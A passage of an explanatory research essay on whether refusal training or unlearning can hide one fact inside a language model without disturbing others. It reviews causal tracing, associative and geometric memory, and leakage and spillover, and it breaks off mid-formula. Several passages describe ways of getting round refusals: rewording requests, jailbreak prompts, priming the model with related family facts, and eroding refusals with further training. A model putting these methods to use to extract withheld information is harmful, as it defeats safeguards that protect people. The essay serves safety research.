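# Whether safety training can isolate individual facts in a large language model

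## What it would mean to isolate one fact

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, from which it learns facts about people, places, chemistry, law and many other subjects. They then train it further, partly so that it refuses certain requests, such as those for instructions for a weapon or a private person's address. Ideally it would refuse only those requests, so a model that won't explain how to make a virus more lethal should still explain how vaccines work.

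How narrow such a refusal can be is disputed. On one view, a model does not store its facts separately, so training it to withhold one fact will either fail to hide that fact or damage its answers about others. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version of this view as an objection to its own proposals. The objection is that knowledge in large models is "so diffuse and interconnected" that nobody can in practice remove a hazardous capability without degrading general reasoning. Declining to state a single fact is a smaller and different task from removing a whole capability. Whether the objection applies there too depends on how a model stores and retrieves facts and how refusal training changes the model.

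The examples use an invented family in which Ana's mother is Beth, Ana's father is Carl, and Carl's wife is Beth. Suppose a developer has a model that can state all three facts and wants it to stop revealing who Ana's mother is. Perfect isolation would mean that nobody can get that fact out of the model, however they phrase the question, and that the model's answers to every other question stay the same.

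### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and more than a hundred in the largest. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

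Each layer updates the hidden states in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens: it scores how relevant each of them is and adds up what they supply, weighted by the scores. This is how "bank" ends up with one vector beside "river" and another beside "deposited". A feed-forward layer then transforms each token's vector separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the whole update in one line:

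$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state of token *i* at layer *l*, *a* is the output of attention and *f* is the output of the feed-forward layer. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so information accumulates from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Given "Ana's mother is", a model that has learned the family's relationships assigns a high probability to "Beth".

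The model's weights are the numbers that govern these steps. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the model computes new hidden states each time. Anything the model retains about Ana from training must therefore be stored in the weights. According to Barolo, about two-thirds of the weights are in the feed-forward layers. The design does not reserve any particular weight for a particular fact.

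### Editing, unlearning and refusing

Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ana, mother, Beth). Its neighbouring facts are those that share a subject, relation or object with it, or that help to imply it. To find out whether a model's hidden states carry certain information, researchers train a probe, a simple predictor that takes the hidden states as input and outputs that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that a probe's success is only a correlation. It shows that the information can be read from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers must alter the internal state and check what happens to the output.

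Knowledge editing changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer for one fact. For example, after Carl remarries, the developer wants the model to name Dora as his wife instead of Beth. Unlearning aims to remove a fact or subject altogether, through further training or a direct change to the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues describe the usual set-up for unlearning, which has a "forget set" of examples whose influence should be removed and a "retain set" whose influence should stay. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that editing and unlearning follow a chain of facts in opposite directions. Someone editing a fact changes a premise and checks that the model's answers about its consequences change too. If Carl is Ana's father, the model should now say that the wife of Ana's father is Dora. Someone unlearning a fact works back from it to the premises from which a questioner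 could infer it.

Refusal training aims to make a model decline certain types of request, not to remove information from it. The developer shows the model examples of requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a learned boundary, where the model either complies fully or refuses outright depending on the intent the request suggests. In one example, OpenAI's model o3 received two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. It answered the one worded as a terse engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The model had learned to refuse a way of asking, so the information was still available to anyone who asked differently.

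For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a scheme called safe-completions, which scores the answer rather than the request. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is. This is closer to what isolating a fact would require, since that also means judging the answer, by whether it reveals who Ana's mother is. But Yuan and colleagues evaluated the scheme on about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts, which cover broad categories such as wrongdoing and hate speech.

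A refusal may come from a separate classifier rather than from the model's weights. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect safeguarded requests or harmful outputs. When a classifier fires, the request goes from Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model, Opus 5. According to its support pages, Anthropic runs these checks on every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at Fable 5's launch as a safety margin, so the breadth of the block is not evidence that virology and everyday biology are inseparable inside the model.

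Classifiers are no longer always fully separate from the model they protect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a linear probe that reads the internal activity of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4, and works alongside separate classifiers. Refusal training puts the model's other knowledge at risk because it changes the model's weights, which the probe does not.

### How facts connect

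Some facts imply others. Someone who learns that Ana's father is Carl and that Carl's wife is Beth can guess that Beth is Ana's mother, though she might be a stepmother. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) write such links as logical rules over triples. The links are between the facts themselves, so they hold whether the family is recorded in a model or a notebook. Some facts are easier to infer from others. In the fictitious families that Wu and colleagues built, rules connect parents, spouses and siblings, but no rule yields a person's year of birth.

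Facts can also share weights or representations, even when neither implies the other. For example, (Ana, mother, Beth) does not imply (Ana, father, Carl), but questions about both contain the token "Ana", and the model may use the hidden state for that token to answer both. Training that suppresses the answer about her mother by changing how the model processes "Ana" could then disturb the answer about her father. Facts that seem unrelated may overlap too. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Overlap between the internal representations of two facts or topics is usually called entanglement. One common measure of it is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high value is a reason to expect interference between the facts, but testing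 for interference requires an intervention.

Finally, the model may combine facts while it is answering. "Who is the wife of Ana's father?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires two facts, (Ana, father, Carl) and (Carl, wife, Beth), linked by Carl, whom the question never names. A model can answer each part correctly and still get the combined question wrong. Unlike implication, which holds whether or not anyone draws the inference, combination depends on the model's skill. If the model is good at combining facts, one harmless-looking question may reveal the name that the developer wanted to withhold. Otherwise, the questioner has to collect the facts and combine them. Siddiqui and colleagues raise the same concern about whole capabilities, which a model might recover by combining benign facts that the removal left intact.

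### Leakage and spillover

An attempt to isolate a fact fails through leakage if users can still get the fact from the model, directly or by inference, after a developer has removed it or trained the model to refuse to give it. It fails through spillover if the intervention changes the model's behaviour on other facts. For example, if a model refuses to answer "Who is Ana's mother?" but answers "Who gave birth to Ana?", the fact has leaked. If the model now also refuses to name Ana's father, or names the wrong man, the intervention has spilled over.

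In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) measure the generalisation and specificity of topic refusals, which are meant to cover one subject and no other. They make a model refuse questions about a harmless concept, such as rivers, and then ask it about broader, narrower and sibling concepts in a hierarchy. Generalisation is the share of questions about narrower concepts, such as the Nile, that the model refuses, and a shortfall is called leakage. Specificity is the share of questions about parent and sibling concepts, such as bodies of water or oceans, that it does not refuse. A shortfall here is called spillover.

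Wu and colleagues measure how well a method removes a fact by recall and accuracy. They look for a smallest set of facts whose removal would make the target fact impossible to deduce. Recall is the share of that set that the method removed. If there are several such sets, they use the one the method came closest to removing entirely. Accuracy is the share of facts outside the set that remain.

The same lost answer can count differently under these measures. Deleting (Carl, wife, Beth) helps to block the deduction about Ana's mother, so it can raise recall in Wu and colleagues' scheme without lowering accuracy. For a user who only wanted to know whom Carl married, the same deletion is collateral damage. A low figure for collateral damage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which neighbouring facts the researchers treated as acceptable losses.

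A model may also retain a fact it refuses to state, which is neither leakage nor spillover. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes linear probes that use a model's hidden states to predict what it would answer under a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its refusals. The predictions were often good, even when the hidden states came from text unrelated to the refused content. This makes no difference to a chat user as long as the refusal holds, but it matters more to someone who has the weights, since further training can erode the refusal. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it, and they count refusal training as suppression. A fact that persists in the hidden states is therefore a failure of unlearning but not of refusal training, which isn't meant to erase it.

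### A strong claim and a weaker one

The claim that knowledge is too interconnected for refusal training to isolate a fact can mean that no training can do so. It can also mean, more mildly, that training can isolate a fact only partially, with leakage, spillover or both.

Part of the strong claim follows from logic alone. As long as a model truthfully answers who Ana's father is and who Carl's wife is, a questioner can work out the rest without the model's help, and no training of the model will prevent it. If isolating a fact means that nobody can infer it and that all its neighbours stay intact, the strong claim is true of every fact that its neighbours imply. In that sense it is equally true of a library that contains the neighbouring facts. The claim is specific to language models only when nothing else gives the fact away, as with most birth years, or when the goal is the more modest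 one that the model itself should neither state the fact nor derive it.

One clean counterexample would refute the strong claim that training can't suppress one fact without disturbing another. The model would have to decline to give the fact under many phrasings and under deliberate attack, and still answer questions about neighbouring facts as well as it did before. It would also have to have known the fact before the training. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) warns that how well a model knows a fact varies a good deal, especially for obscure people and specialised relations, and that tests which ignore this can overstate how well unlearning worked. Repeated failure to isolate a fact would make the strong claim more plausible but wouldn't prove it, because the next method might succeed. A proof would have to show why any change that suppresses one fact must disturb another.

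Overlapping storage alone does not provide that reason. Barez and colleagues stress that finding an internal mechanism, and even confirming what it causes, does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Training may also be able to control behaviour without changing the overlapping storage, because a refusal could take effect after the model has retrieved the fact.

Testing the weaker claim requires measuring how much of the fact still leaks, how much the refusal spills over, and which neighbouring facts it affects. It also requires finding the cause of the spillover. A model trained to refuse questions about Ana's mother may begin refusing questions about her father because the two facts overlap inside the model, or because the training examples didn't show which questions it should still answer. If overlap is the cause, spillover should be worst between facts with similar hidden states,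 and it should persist after the developer adds neighbouring questions with ordinary answers to the training set. If the training examples are the cause, adding those questions should mostly eliminate the spillover.

Siddiqui and colleagues respond to the charge of futility by arguing that imperfect removal is still useful, because it makes dangerous knowledge harder to extract and most adversaries have limited resources. The weaker claim is compatible with that reply. It matters most for dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate work and serious harm. Vaccine development and pathogen synthesis both require virology, so a refusal that also blocks neighbouring facts may withhold the ones a vaccine researcher needs.

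## How a model retrieves a fact

A refusal could take effect before, during or after the retrieval of a fact. Training would have to change different parts of the model in each case, and how much it disturbs neighbouring facts depends on what else those parts do.

Retrieval is easiest to follow with a short prompt such as "The capital of France is". A model's final step turns a hidden state into word probabilities, and researchers can apply that step after an earlier layer to see which words are most probable at that point. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using 225 prompts that asked for the capitals of 15 countries. At the last token, "is", the country's name stood out at layer 9, and the capital's name overtook it at layer 10. These readings don't show where the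 capital's name came from.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find which hidden states an answer depends on. They run the model on the same prompt several times. In the clean run, the model reads "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a high probability, and the researchers record every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "France", which obscures the subject and lowers the probability of "Paris". In the restored run, they add the noise again but reset one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that hidden state carried information that the answer depends on. They repeat the restored run for every token and layer to map where that information is.

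Two differences in probability summarise the result. Writing *o* for the correct object:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state to its noise-free value, the one for the last token of the subject's name at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Hidden states at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model is about to give the answer there. The strong effect at the subject's name, so much earlier, was a surprise.

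Most of that effect came from the feed-forward layers. Restoring only their output at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring hidden states in the lowest layers no longer helped when the researchers held the later feed-forward layers at their corrupted values. This suggests that those hidden states matter mainly because of how the later feed-forward layers process them.

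Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve a subject's properties as the model processes the subject's name, and they based a fact-editing method on that conclusion. But causal tracing alone doesn't establish where the fact is stored. A hidden state contains what all the earlier layers have added, so restoring it can bring back an answer that several of those layers helped produce.

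### Enrichment and extraction

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information gets from the subject to the end of the prompt in GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). Only attention moves information between tokens, so they blocked the last token from attending to the subject, a few layers at a time, and measured how the probability of the answer changed. Blocking it in the middle and upper layers cut that probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers.

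From these and other experiments, Geva and colleagues describe retrieval as three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the subject's hidden state with many of its attributes.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last token.
3. Attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

In the example, the model adds information about France to the hidden state for "France" and encodes at the last token that the question is about a capital. Attention then copies "Paris" from the "France" position to the last token.

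To check for enrichment, the researchers took the 50 highest-scoring words for the subject's hidden state and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Some words were only loosely related to the subject, such as "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which appeared alongside "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president. Switching off the early feed-forward layers' updates to the subject reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention's updates reduced it by less than 30%.

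Geva and colleagues then tested whether extraction needs the enrichment. They fed the subject's hidden states from an early layer to attention in the later layers, as if enrichment had stopped early. Normally, for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the eventual answer was the top word in what attention added to the last token in at least one layer. With the early subject states, this extraction rate fell by up to 50%. The same substitution for the other tokens had less effect, so their hidden states seem to be ready much sooner. Attention also did more than copy the most prominent word in the subject's hidden state, where the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average before extraction.

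Attention still extracted the answer in many cases after the substitution, so enrichment can't be the only source of answers. Each layer's attention has several heads, which work in parallel and have their own weights. In 30.2% of the cases where GPT-2's attention extracted the answer, and 39.3% of GPT-J's, the weights of at least one head already linked the subject's name to that answer. Many of these links were in the same few heads, each of which held hundreds.

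Lv and colleagues found a head of this type in GPT-2 small, but they attribute most of the lookup to a late feed-forward layer. In their account, attention carries "France" itself to the last token, where this layer steers the hidden state towards "Paris". A lookup at the token "France" may happen whatever the user wants to know about France. If the lookup happens at the last token, the model already has the whole question, so refusal training could in principle change the lookup for capitals alone.

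### Contributions that add up

Both places may contribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) argue in *Summing Up The Facts* that a model reaches the answer by adding up several signals, most of which could not identify it alone. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. Because each layer adds to the hidden state, they could measure how much each head raised or lowered the score of any word, and how much of that effect came from the subject and how much from the relation.

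Some attention heads, called subject heads, attend mainly to the subject and promote its attributes regardless of the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Relation heads attend mainly to the relation. When the question is about a capital, they promote many capitals, in roughly the same proportions whatever the country. Mixed heads attend to both and tend to promote the right answer more than others of the same type. The feed-forward layers at the last token also promote answers of the right type, without singling out the correct one.

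The model ranks the right answer first because both the subject and the relation in the question add to that answer's score. When Chughtai and colleagues asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the model's top candidate was "France", followed by "Belgium" and "Paris". Belgium is a country, and Paris is where the tower stands, but only France fits both the subject and the relation. The researchers compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by six by giving it one point if it is divisible by two, another if it is divisible by three, and accepting it only if it scores more than 1.5.

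If a model names Ana's mother this way, weakening a head that reads "Ana" would also affect answers about her father, and weakening one that reads "mother" would affect answers about other people's mothers. Only the combination of subject and relation is specific to the fact, so a narrow refusal would need to depend on both together.

The evidence comes from only 106 prompts covering 10 relations. Chughtai and colleagues found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models. But they acknowledge that the boundaries between the types are partly arbitrary, and they didn't establish how much each mechanism contributes.

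Chughtai and colleagues also suggest a partial explanation for the "reversal curse", the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail at "B is A". The heads they found lead from a subject to its attribute but not back. They call their evidence for this explanation indirect. If the explanation is right, training a model not to name Beth when asked about Ana's mother might leave it able to name Ana when asked about Beth's daughter, provided it had also learned the fact in that direction.

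### Relations as linear maps

For some relations, the step from subject to answer is surprisingly simple. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that they could often replace it with one matrix multiplication and one addition:

$$\text{LRE}_r(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

Here *s* is the subject's hidden state at a middle layer, *W* is a matrix and *b* a vector for the relation *r*, and the output approximates the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object. The constant β scales up *W*, which tends to be too small. To get *W* and *b* from the model itself, Hernandez and colleagues calculated how the final hidden state would respond to small changes in the subject's hidden state for each of eight example subjects, and averaged the results. If such a map exists for "capital of", the same matrix takes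 France to Paris and other countries to their capitals.

They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. The measure was how often the map predicted the same first token as the full model for a new subject. For 48% of the relations, it did so for a majority of subjects. Results varied widely between relations:

| Relation | Share of subjects where the map agreed with GPT-J |
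|---|---|
| Country to capital city | 84% |
| Athlete to sport | 78% |
| Person to occupation | 41% |
| Company to chief executive | under 6% |

The percentages for capitals, sports and occupations are for one wording of the prompt, but other wordings changed them by only a few points.

Agreement could be a coincidence, so the researchers also ran the map in reverse. They calculated how to change the hidden state for "Miles Davis" so that the map would output "guitar" instead of "trumpet", made that change inside the model, and checked whether the model's answer became "guitar". Such edits changed the answer as intended for 94% of the capitals and 90% of the sports, so the maps capture something the model uses.

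Linear maps did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method the researchers tried reproduced more than 6% of its answers. They suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer. They also estimated each map from only eight examples, so more data might reveal a linear map that they missed. The private facts that developers often want a model to withhold can also be names, such as that of Ana's mother, so the linear maps that work for capitals may not work for them.

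Where a linear map exists, changing it would affect every subject that uses it. For example, changing the map to suppress Paris as the capital of France could also disrupt the model's recall of other capitals.

### What a name brings with it

A transformer processes text from left to right, and the hidden states for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "France's capital is", the hidden states for "France" therefore contain no information about the question. If enrichment adds "Paris" to those hidden states, it does so without any influence from "capital", and it also adds whatever else the model associates with France.

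That argument doesn't cover "The capital of France is", where the relation comes first. But Hernandez and colleagues also applied their maps to hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject's name, and the maps worked about as well. The hidden states therefore contained the information even though the prompts didn't mention the relation. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, found a particularly clear form of this in small transformers trained on artificial facts, where each subject's vector was approximately the sum of its attributes' vectors.

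A model can retrieve a fact without stating it, so one that refuses to say who Ana's mother is may still retrieve the name, perhaps even when the user asks about her father. Hernandez and colleagues showed this gap between retrieving and stating by prompting GPT-J with falsehoods. For instance, they stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then had the model complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. When they applied the linear map for the relation to the model's hidden states, the true answer came first 54% of the time and was in the top three 71% of the time. Repeating a falsehood is not the same as refusing, but the linear probes that recover refused answers suggest that refusal can also leave a fact readable inside the model.

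When a model processes a name such as "Ana", it retrieves many facts about that person, so training that targets one fact by changing this step is likely to affect the others. Training that changes only what the model does after reading the whole question can leave the other facts intact.

### Newer and larger models

These accounts are based mostly on models that are small and old by current standards. More recent work supports the general sequence, but not the idea that every model uses the same components or that each fact has one location.

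Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models from several families. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar pattern, with strong effects in the early feed-forward layers. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention mattered more. Their tests disagreed at first, because replacing attention's output with its corrupted version had little effect in the Qwen models. They concluded that this method didn't suppress attention enough, so they deleted the output altogether, and the results again pointed to early attention. The four models they discuss in most detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, so the comparison is more informative about differences between families than about size.

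In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used two larger models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each with about 8 billion weights. They looked for a set of layers that the subject's hidden state must pass through for the model to answer correctly. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let some layers process "Angela Merkel" and filled the others with hidden states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it didn't need the layers they had filled in. They continued until every remaining layer was necessary.

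For most facts, the subject's hidden state had everything the model needed by the early to middle layers, as the earlier work had found. But building up that information took several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative route, usually longer and through deeper layers, so an intervention that blocks only the usual route might not stop the model from retrieving the fact. Hochman and colleagues exposed these alternatives by interfering with the model, so it isn't clear how readily an ordinary prompt would activate one.

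Prompts can make retrieval easier. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) examines why reasoning before answering helps models such as Gemini-2.5-Flash, a commercial Google model, with factual questions. It reports that the written reasoning seldom contained step-by-step deductions and more often listed candidate answers or related facts. When the researchers extracted those facts and supplied them with the question, the model recalled more answers than it did with dummy text, even with reasoning switched off. The experiment doesn't show which layers or heads were responsible, but it suggests that someone trying to get the name of Ana's mother out of a model could make progress by first mentioning other facts about the family, including ones that don't imply the answer.

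## Whether facts are stored as separate entries or in a shared geometry

Retrieval experiments trace which layers and tokens an answer depends on, but they don't show how the weights store a fact. On one account, a weight matrix works like a lookup table, and each fact is an entry that a developer could in principle change without affecting the others. On another, the model arranges people, places and other entities in a space where their positions encode how they are related. Changing one relation then means changing positions that other relations also depend on.

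### Associative memory

Researchers call the lookup-table account associative memory. Each fact has a key, a vector that represents the question ("Ana's mother"), and a value, a vector that represents the answer ("Beth"). Multiplying the value by the transposed key gives a matrix called an outer product, and the memory is the sum of these matrices over all facts:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

To look up fact *j*, the model multiplies *W* by its key. If every key has length 1, the result is:

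$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

The first term is the right answer. The rest is interference from the other facts, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with the key for *j*. For keys of length 1, this overlap is the cosine similarity. If the keys are all at right angles, the interference disappears and the facts are separate, even though they share every weight in the matrix.

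Random keys come close to this. Two random vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, which is 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. If the matrix holds 1,000 facts, reading out one of them also brings in the other 999 values, each with a weight of about 1/64. Their directions are random too, so they partly cancel, and their sum has a length of about √999/64, or 0.49, which is about half the length of the right answer. This error is spread over thousands of dimensions, so it adds little to the score of any one candidate answer. When the model scores candidates by their dot product with the result, the right one scores about 1 and a typical wrong one scores within about 0.02 of zero.

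Keys for related facts can overlap far more than random keys. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) describes a one-layer transformer in which attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector, and the feed-forward layer uses the sum as the key. The keys for "Ana's mother" and "Ana's father" therefore both include the vector for "Ana". If the vectors for "Ana", "mother" and "father" are nearly at right angles, the two keys overlap by about 0.5, which is 32 times as much as random keys. The keys for Ana's mother and somebody else's mother overlap by the same amount.

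This overlap determines how far a refusal would spread if training added it to the matrix as another entry. Suppose the new entry links "Ana's mother" to a refusal with strength *s*, where an ordinary fact has strength 1. The question about her mother gives Beth a score of 1 and refusal a score of *s*, so the model refuses if *s* is above 1. The question about her father gives Carl a score of 1 and refusal a score of *s*/2, so the model still answers if *s* is below 2, which means any strength between 1 and 2 isolates the fact.

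The range of strengths that blocks only the intended facts narrows as the developer adds refusals about the same person, because the refusals reinforce one another. With ten refused facts about Ana, each entry needs a strength of only 0.18, but above 0.2 the ten together also override the answer about her father.

The developer can avoid the spillover by choosing a new entry whose key is at right angles to the "father" key. Subtracting half of the "father" key from the "mother" key gives such a vector. An entry with this key pushes the model towards refusing to name Ana's mother without affecting the question about her father. The same method can protect more facts, but in 4,096 dimensions no nonzero vector is at right angles to 4,096 independent keys, so a single matrix can fully protect at most 4,095 of them. Including neighbouring questions with their ordinary answers in the training set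 could steer training towards such an entry.

A real feed-forward layer has two matrices, not one, with a nonlinear function between them that can reduce the interference. The layer that Nichani and colleagues construct in effect raises each overlap to a power. Squaring, for example, turns 0.5 into 0.25 and 1/64 into about 1/4,000. But their construction needs a width of roughly *d*² to square the overlaps, or nearly 17 million for 4,096 dimensions.

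### How many facts fit

Keys at right angles would make every fact separate, but a space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* such keys. Nichani and colleagues proved that a *d*-by-*d* matrix with random keys and values can store about *d*² facts, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 4,096 dimensions, that raises the limit from 4,096 facts to nearly 17 million. The interference formula suggests this is because the noise in any one candidate's score is about √*N*/*d* for *N* facts, which stays below the right answer's score of 1 until *N* reaches about *d*². A model that stores far more facts than it has dimensions therefore needs some overlap between keys.

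The result for a single matrix assumes that no two questions have the same answer. If some do, as when many people share a birthplace, the capacity may fall to about *d* facts. For a feed-forward layer of width *m*, Nichani and colleagues proved a capacity of about *m* × *d* facts, again ignoring logarithmic factors. They then trained small memories of both kinds, and the most facts each could store with at least 99% accuracy grew as the theory predicted.

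Nichani and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on invented facts, with the subject and relation hidden among irrelevant tokens. The number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its total number of weights. Models with fewer feed-forward weights could store as many facts if they had more attention weights, so the facts didn't have to be in one type of component. When the researchers followed a simplified version through training, it first learned only what kind of answer each relation calls for. At that stage, a model asked for the capital of France would name a random country's capital.

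Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, show how to build, without training, a feed-forward layer (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that stores a given list of facts. Information theory sets a minimum size for such a layer. Choosing one of 1,024 possible answers takes 10 bits, so storing an unpredictable answer for each of 1,000 people takes about 10,000 bits. The number of weights must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of keys (here, people) times the logarithm of the number of possible values (here, answers). Nichani and colleagues' guarantee for their feed-forward construction exceeds this minimum by a factor of that logarithm to the eleventh power. Dugan and colleagues' construction matches the minimum's rate of growth when the value vectors are far enough apart.

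Their layer first converts each key into a short code for its value, then expands the code into a full vector. They find the weights for the first step by solving a system of linear equations that includes every fact. Changing one answer and solving again could alter a large share of those weights, but every other answer would still be correct. Facts that share weights throughout a layer can therefore still be changed separately, if whoever makes the change can account for all the other facts.

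Dugan and colleagues tested a version of this on a one-layer transformer trained on sentences about authors and their books. They replaced the whole feed-forward layer with one that held different facts. The model recalled the new facts with over 99% accuracy, and its prediction error on other words rose by only about 3%. When they changed 10% of the facts, replacing the layer scored twice as high as three established editing methods on a measure that combined success on the edited facts, accuracy under rephrasing and preservation of other facts. But the method needs a full list of the facts in the layer and their keys, which the developer of a large language model doesn't have.

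The number of facts a layer can store also depends on how well separated the value vectors are. Dugan and colleagues define a measure of how easily a layer's output can single out one value from the rest. This measure predicted the layer size needed for a fixed number of facts almost perfectly, both for their own layers and for trained ones. Spreading the value vectors more evenly let a layer store more facts, but made it harder for the surrounding transformer to use. The layers that were hardest to use were also the ones whose output changed most sharply with small changes in the input.

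These capacity results all come from small models and random facts. Dugan and colleagues note that the inputs to feed-forward layers in real transformers are unevenly distributed, so interference in a large model is probably worse than the figure for random keys.

### Geometric memory

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) argue that models memorise facts in a way they call geometric memory, which is something like drawing a railway map from a list of neighbouring stations. The map shows how far apart two distant stations are, even though the list doesn't state it.

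They describe facts as a graph, in which each entity is a node and each fact is an edge between two nodes. In both accounts, the model assigns a vector Φ to each node and computes a score for each pair of nodes *u* and *v*:

$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^{\top} W \,\Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

In associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary labels and *W* holds the facts. The score is high only for pairs that training linked directly. In geometric memory, the vectors hold the facts, and the score also reflects how closely two nodes are connected through other nodes.

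To find out which kind of memory models form, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a star-shaped graph with thousands of separate paths running out from a central node. They trained a 12-layer transformer on the individual edges, in both directions. For 75% of the paths, they also trained it to output the first node after the centre, given the node at the far end. They then tested it on the remaining paths, for which it had trained only on individual edges.

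With a lookup table, the model would have to work back along the path one edge at a time, for up to ten steps, without writing any of them down. It would also have to learn this procedure from the final answer alone, which should become exponentially harder as the path gets longer. Yet on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy on the unseen paths was as high as 100%, while a random guess would have been right once in several thousand attempts. Inside the model, the vector for the end of each path was closer to the first node of the same path than to the first nodes of other paths. If the model had placed all the nodes of a path close together, finding the right first node would take one step instead of ten.

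The same type of model did no better than chance when the researchers put a much smaller graph in the prompt instead of training the model on it. A model can therefore have access to a connection through its weights that it fails to work out from the same facts in a prompt. A questioner might collect the neighbouring facts and infer a withheld fact, but the model may also have already encoded the connection during training, even if no training text stated it.

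The arrangement also appeared when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models only on edges, with no path-finding. They ruled out several explanations for why the models learned a geometry instead of a lookup table. The models had room for a lookup table, because small models with the same design learned one when the researchers fixed the node vectors at random values. A lookup table was also easier to learn. In wide models trained on tiny graphs, it formed in two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. The geometry was not much more compact either, since a lookup table for a graph with few edges per node is at most twice as complex.

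Part of the answer may lie in how training treats the broad patterns in a graph. Let *A* be the table of direct links, with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. *A* is a weighted sum of patterns, its eigenvectors, and the weights are called eigenvalues:

$$A = \sum_n \lambda_n e_n e_n^{\top} \qquad\qquad A^{\ell} = \sum_n \lambda_n^{\ell}\, e_n e_n^{\top}$$

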